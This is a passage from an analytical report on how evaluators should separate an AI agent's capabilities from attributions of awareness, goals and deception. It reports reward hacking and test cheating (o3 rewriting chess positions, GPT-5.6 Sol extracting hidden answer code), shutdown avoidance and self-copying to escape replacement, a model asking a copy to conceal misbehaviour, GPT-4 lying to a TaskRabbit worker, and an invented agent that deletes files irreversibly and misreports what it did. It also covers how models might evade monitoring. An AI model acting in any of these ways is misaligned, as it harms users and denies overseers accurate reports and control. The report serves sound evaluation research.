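The same question arises for proposals to make AI agents obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. But for many offences, whether a human's act is illegal depends on what he knew or intended. Someone who destroys another person's files may commit a crime if he saw the risk, but not if he honestly believed the files were his own. Applying such a rule to an AI agent requires either attributing a state of mind to it or replacing that part of the rule with an objective standard.

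### A mind of a known kind

Courts can often infer what a defendant noticed from how obvious the danger was. If an adult lights a fire against a wooden wall and says he never thought the wall might burn, a jury may reasonably disbelieve him. Jurors know roughly what adults notice because they are adults, and they remember being 12, so they can make a fair guess about how a child's understanding falls short.

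This inference is much weaker for an AI system, whose abilities may not come in the combinations that people expect. A language model might explain in detail how fires spread and still not register that the command it is about to send will switch on a real heater. It might also spot, in thousands of lines of code, a dangerous error that no juror would find. The agent may thus miss a risk that is obvious to people, or notice one that they would miss. The standard of the ordinary, prudent person is therefore a poor guide to what the agent itself noticed, though it still works as a rule for the companies that deploy AI, because people run them.

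An evaluator can make up for some of this by rerunning an agent's task with the danger removed, as in the previous section. No court has this kind of evidence. The Lords could not send the boys back to the yard with the bin moved away from the wall, or with a note beside it about the danger of fire. Comparing the agent's behavior across runs gives better evidence of awareness than how obvious the danger looks to a person.

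Courts and evaluators also ask about awareness for different reasons. A criminal court decides whether a defendant deserves punishment and acquits if there is reasonable doubt, so a defendant who is acquitted may still have seen the risk. An evaluator who isn't sure whether an agent saw a danger should leave the question open rather than record the agent as unaware. Excusing those who couldn't see a risk also doesn't make anyone safer. The fire in the yard did £1 million of damage although neither boy foresaw it, and an agent that can't see a danger may cause more harm than one that sees it and sometimes stops.

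## How should an evaluator keep the assessment of capability apart from the attribution of a mental state?

Evaluators can rerun an agent's task, but they still have to interpret the results. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how some people explain language models' success by human-like capacities and others by shallow pattern matching. An evaluator can err by denying a system abilities and mental states that it has or by attributing ones that it lacks.

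### Failures that come from the test

A test usually requires abilities besides the one it is supposed to measure. Psychologists call these extra requirements *task demands*. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, long before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same effect in 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured each ability in two ways. To test grammar, for example, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding version, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more correct, so it also had to understand the question and answer with a number. Models generally did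 worse on the demanding version, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. A weak system therefore scores lower both because it has less ability and because it is worse at showing the ability it has.

However, part of the gap may be due to luck. For analogies and trick questions, Hu and Frank compared choosing between given answers with writing an answer out. A model that knows nothing will sometimes choose the right answer by chance but will almost never write it. On the trick questions, small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting wrong one, but they preferred odd answers to both. The grammar test doesn't have this problem, since guessing gets half the items right in both versions. An evaluator should compare the score on each version of a test with the score that guessing would get.

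Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute that depended on a task demand. Webb and colleagues had found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which removes some obstacles of this kind.

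An evaluator who blames the test for a failure can check that explanation by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether performance recovers. Without this check, any failure could be excused by blaming the test. If the models solve the shuffled puzzles once they have a counting tool, counting was the problem, but if they still fail, the failure needs another explanation.

A capable subject can also fail a test because it lacks motivation. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of the mirror test, in which an animal with a mark on its body sees its reflection. An animal that doesn't try to remove the mark may recognise itself but not care about the mark.

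### Judging by human methods

Some people accept that a model succeeds at a task but deny that it is competent, because it does the task differently from a human. Millière and Rathkopf call this *mechanistic chauvinism*. They argue that a model is competent at addition if its method works for new numbers, even if the method is unfamiliar, but not if it looks up sums in a huge memorised table.

An evaluator can make the same mistake about awareness of risk. Before deleting a file, an agent might compare the file's contents with every other file on the disk and stop if it finds no match. A person would more likely stop because they remember how long the file took to write. If the agent's check works on new files and affects what the agent does, the agent is aware of the risk by this report's definition, even though it feels no alarm.

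Millière and Rathkopf argue that human thought is a good place to start when assessing language models but should not be a necessary condition. They are answering the objection that human thought should be the standard because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. If the definition of an ability included how human brains produce it, no computer could have it, and no experiment would be needed to show this. Their answer is convincing, but the method a system uses still matters for predicting what it will do. The agent that compares file contents might refuse to delete a worthless file because no other file matches it, and might delete a signed contract because an identical copy exists in a folder due for deletion tomorrow. An evaluator who knows the method can test the cases where it is likely to fail.

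### Imperfect performance

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use the name *Performance–Existence Fallacy* for the belief that poor performance is evidence of missing mental capacities. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans are mindless because no human can remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

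These examples show that a mind doesn't require good performance, but poor performance can still be evidence about a mental state. In the first section's chess example, a single loss by a strong program made the odds that it wasn't trying twenty times higher. We also have a lot of other evidence that children have minds, including their similarity to adults, and much of it has no equivalent for a language model.

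Cappelen and Dever also criticise the claim that a language model is "just" autocomplete. It could be autocomplete and something more, as a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but also money. They argue that nobody has shown that text prediction explains everything the model does, and that a sceptic who says it does begs the question if understanding isn't among the things to be explained. This is a good response to a sceptic who only asserts the claim, but a sceptic can sometimes make the case that a simple mechanism explains what a particular system does. Carruthers did so for the digger wasp, whose building follows a separate stopping rule at each stage.

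Exposing bad arguments against a mental state also doesn't show that a system has it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Cappelen and Dever's own conclusion that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". That claim needs its own evidence, and it covers many states that an evaluator should assess one at a time.

### Anecdotes and missing controls

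Researchers who expect to find mental states can be just as careless. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI *scheming*, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had calculated how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

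Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar faults in some research on scheming. One study reported that models cheated at chess by hacking the game. It counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. But such a move may just be a bad one, in which case the study treated a lack of skill as dishonesty. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated, since it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

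Other studies lacked a suitable comparison. In some, researchers told a model to complete a task at all costs and also to shut down, and reported that it sometimes avoided shutting down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend. If its responses are just as inconsistent, the contradiction explains the result, and there is no need to suppose that the model wants to stay switched on.

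Defenders of this research can say that a single alarming example is enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues agree that examples can draw attention to a risk, but they reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the stakes are high. They point out that one example doesn't show whether the behaviour will recur. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be a cheat or may have made a mistake.

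An evaluator can respect both concerns by separating the judgement about whether an agent has a goal from the decision about whether to add a safeguard. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent has a goal that would lead it to cause £1 million of damage, and a £10,000 safeguard would prevent the damage. The expected loss without the safeguard is £50,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. The evaluator can recommend it without claiming that the agent has the goal.

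The comparison with apes is less apt in two respects. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly. Research on animals has also improved, and *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from it. Some newer evidence of misbehaviour also comes from models in use rather than invented scenarios. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's incident reports on its model GPT-5.6 Sol include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Evaluators still need to know how often this happens and under what instructions.

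### The captcha story

The best-known story of an AI system deceiving someone shows how much the instructions matter. In the historian Yuval Noah Harari's televised account, GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It used TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people, to ask a worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said that it had a vision impairment.

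The testers' record, however, suggests that they supplied the plan. The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, told the model that it couldn't solve captchas and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a captcha-solving service. It also gave the model a TaskRabbit login. Nautilus adds that the testers gave the model a false name, Mary Brown, and a credit card, dealt with TaskRabbit on its behalf, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track.

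But the testers don't seem to have supplied the lie. When prompted to think aloud, the model generated the reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse (Boing Boing, 2023). Nautilus argues that the model's answer was statistically likely because the internet is full of accounts of blind people struggling with captchas. That may explain the particular excuse, but not why the model made one up at all. The false name explains that better because it had already presented the model as a human.

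Two changes to the test would help separate these explanations. The testers could leave out the false name, and they could have the worker ask his question only after he has handed over the account. If the model lies only when the truth might lead the worker to refuse to help, it is using the lie as a means to its goal. If it lies whenever it has a human name, it is probably playing the part. The existing record is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a lie that served a goal it was given, but it is no evidence that GPT-4 thought of the plan or had a goal of its own.

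A similar problem affects a story that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told in 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Nautilus traces the story to an experiment in which researchers had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost". Hinton told Nautilus that he had relied on a different document. He also argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't try to make sure that nobody can stop them. In Hinton's argument, survival is a means to the goal the agent was given, so the agent should stop protecting itself once someone withdraws that goal. An experiment that never withdraws the goal can't show whether survival is a means or an end.

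### Papers that assume the answer

Adrian de Wynter, an AI researcher at Microsoft, reviewed hundreds of computer science papers over two years and examined how they treated human-like traits in language models. IBM (2026) reports that 57% assumed the models have such traits. Of the papers that set out to study the traits, 77% concluded that the models have them.

The second figure alone isn't evidence of bias, because some of the papers may have been right. "Human-like traits" range from understanding a sentence to having a conscience, and papers on the simpler ones should often get positive results. The papers one person reviewed may also be unrepresentative. The first figure is more worrying, because an experiment that takes a trait for granted can't show that the trait is missing.

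In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), de Wynter built a simple neural network inside the computer game, using goats to carry the signals. Words that researchers apply to language models, such as "cooperating", then seem to apply to the goats. He told 404 Media that he wanted to show formally that "we anthropomorphise too readily".

The goat example doesn't show that language models lack mental states, and de Wynter doesn't claim that it does. If someone could simulate a human brain with enough goats, that wouldn't show that humans have no goals. His practical conclusion is that researchers should say in advance what they will measure, and should not start by assuming that the model has the trait. Most of the tests in this report meet that requirement. For example, a chess program made of goats would pass or fail the reversed-payoff test just as an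 ordinary one would.

### When a capability score depends on a goal

In all these mistakes, people misread a system's mental state because of its capability or performance. What a system is trying to do can also distort the measurement of its capability. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

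METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
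| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Each way of counting the cheating attempts assumes something different about what the model could have done honestly. In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three, and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the testers discard those attempts. If the model could have solved three of the five honestly, the correct rate is 50%, which none of the three methods gives.

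A better method is to close the loopholes and run the five tasks again, which would measure what the model can do when it can't cheat. The cheating belongs in a separate statement about propensity. It suggests that the model was pursuing a good score rather than trying to do the task as the testers intended, but METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

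### An agent that deletes files

An evaluator can avoid most of these errors by taking the questions in a fixed order. In an invented case, a historian asks an agent to shrink a project folder from 14 GB to under 10 GB, starting with the biggest folders. The agent deletes a 5 GB folder called "raw", which held the only recordings of her interviews, then reports that it has kept everything important. The project also contains an empty folder called "backup".

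One colleague says the agent obviously knew what it was destroying and lied about it. Another says it couldn't have known, because it had got a simple sum wrong that morning.

The evaluator first names the mental state and the goal being attributed. The first colleague has combined several claims. The agent may have had the goal it was given, to make the folder smaller, or a goal of its own, to destroy the recordings. It may have been aware that the recordings could be lost for good, and it may have known that its closing message was false. The evaluator writes down each claim separately, along with the results that would count against it.

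The evaluator should next work out what capability each claim requires. To be aware of this danger, the agent must be able to tell that the command deletes files permanently, that no other copy exists, and that the recordings matter. It doesn't have to be good at sums, so the second colleague's evidence is irrelevant.

The evaluator then *measures that capability separately*, using questions that require as little else as possible. Suppose the agent correctly identifies whether a file has another copy in 47 of 50 cases, and does equally well on the other two points. If it had done no better than guessing, even on better-designed questions, the evaluator could have ruled out awareness of this risk. But its success doesn't settle whether it was aware of the risk, because the evaluator told it what to check.

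The evaluator therefore lists rival explanations and runs tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct. Each test in the table consists of 100 runs of the original task with one change. When the task was unchanged, the agent deleted the recordings in 85 runs.

| Explanation | Change to the task | Deletions expected if it is right | Deletions in 100 runs (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
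| Confusion: it thought the "backup" folder held copies | Remove that folder | Far fewer | 40 |
| Instruction: it was told to start with the biggest folders | Leave out that instruction | Far fewer | 83 |
| Habit: it deletes folders called "raw" | Rename the folder | Far fewer | 86 |
| Disregard: it saw the danger but put the size limit first | Add a 5 GB folder of disposable files | Almost none | 40 |
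| Harmful goal: it wanted to destroy the recordings | Remove the size limit | About as many as before | 0 |

The instruction and the folder's name made no clear difference. The agent left the recordings alone when there was no size limit, which is strong evidence against a goal of destroying them. Removing the empty folder halved the deletions, so confusion was clearly an important cause.

The disposable files help the evaluator estimate how often the agent noticed the danger. An agent that notices it should delete the disposable files, while one that doesn't has no reason to prefer either folder and should delete the recordings about half the time. The agent deleted the recordings in 40 runs, so it was probably unaware of the danger in about 80. When the evaluator also removes the empty "backup" folder, the agent deletes the recordings in only 10 runs, which lowers the estimate to about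 20.

If we assume that an unaware agent always deletes the recordings in the runs without disposable files, we can use these estimates to work out how many of those deletions had each cause. In the original task, about 80 of the 85 deletions would have happened because the agent didn't see the danger, and about 5 because it disregarded it. Without the misleading folder, each cause would account for 20 of the 40 deletions. In both versions, the agent went ahead in about a quarter of the runs in which it noticed the danger (5 of 20 and 20 of 80). The tests have therefore revealed that the agent sometimes disregards a danger it has noticed, but this second problem probably didn't cause the historian's loss.

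With 100 runs, the estimate of 80 could be wrong by nearly 20 in either direction, so the evaluator should report that awareness was unlikely rather than give its probability as 5 in 85. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, so the agent might also have recognised the tests and behaved differently because of it. The evaluator should therefore compare the results with records of ordinary use.

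Finally, the evaluator *reports capability, propensity and attribution in separate statements*, each with its own confidence.

| Kind of statement | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | When asked, the agent can tell whether deleting a file would destroy the only copy | High |
| Propensity | Under a size limit, it often deletes the only copy of something, especially if another folder looks like a backup | High for tasks like this one, low for others |
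| Attribution | It was trying to get the folder under 10 GB | Very high |
| Attribution | It was aware that the recordings might be lost | Low, perhaps 10% |
| Attribution | It had a goal of destroying the recordings | Very low |
| Attribution | It knew that its closing message was false | No higher than for awareness |

The last entry follows because, as Summerfield and colleagues explain, an agent deceives someone only if it gives false information while internally representing the truth. If the agent thought the recordings were safe in the backup folder, its message was an honest mistake.

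A single safety score would have hidden these differences. The developers need to make the agent check that a backup isn't empty, and they need to change what it does when it notices a danger. Training it to be less hostile would not fix either problem.

### "It cannot do harm" and "it has no harmful goal"

The agent that deleted the recordings probably had no harmful goal, but it still did harm. Another agent might keep trying to steal passwords but never find the file that contains them, in which case it has a harmful goal but has so far done no harm. That an agent did harm and that it has a harmful goal are independent claims, and an evaluator needs different evidence for each.

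A claim that an agent *cannot* do harm depends on its skills, tools and permissions, and on the defences around it. Giving the agent an administrator's password can immediately make the claim false. After an upgrade, evaluators have to establish it again from the beginning.

Upgrading an agent can weaken the evidence that it has no harmful goal, though greater capability alone doesn't make that claim false. The earlier version may have had such a goal but shown no sign of it because it couldn't recognise an opportunity to pursue it. The training that made the agent more capable may also have changed its goals, particularly if they are messy in Carlsmith's sense. And a more capable agent may be better at hiding what it is doing.

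METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour is evidence of good goals only to the extent that monitoring would have detected bad behaviour. Suppose monitoring would catch 90% of models with a harmful goal and never wrongly accuse a harmless one. A clean record then divides the odds of a harmful goal by ten. If an upgraded model hides so well that monitoring would catch only 20%, the same record reduces the odds by only a fifth. METR thinks that settling the matter requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary tests before release don't provide.

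Summerfield and colleagues argue that a capable system that fully complies poses a different order of risk from one that doesn't, because people can tell it what to do. They are replying to the view that only capability matters, since any system that can do serious harm is a risk. They add that nobody knows whether propensity grows with capability, so researchers have to test the two separately. A compliant system may obey a malicious user or make a disastrous mistake, so limits on its access are still necessary even when there is evidence that its goals are good.

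The chance that an agent does deliberate harm is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If an agent tries in 2% of cases and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, it does harm in one case in 5,000. An upgrade that raises its success rate to 50% raises the rate of harm to one case in 100, even though the agent's goals haven't changed. An evaluator who had recorded only the original rate of harm would have had no warning of the increase.

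Accidental harm can change in the opposite direction. Suppose an upgraded version of the file-deleting agent always notices when it is about to delete the only copy of something, but goes ahead a quarter of the time. In the historian's task, it would delete the recordings in 25 runs out of 100 instead of 85. The agent would do far less damage, but it would now be aware of the risk every time it deleted them. Making it even better at finding copies would not prevent those deletions.
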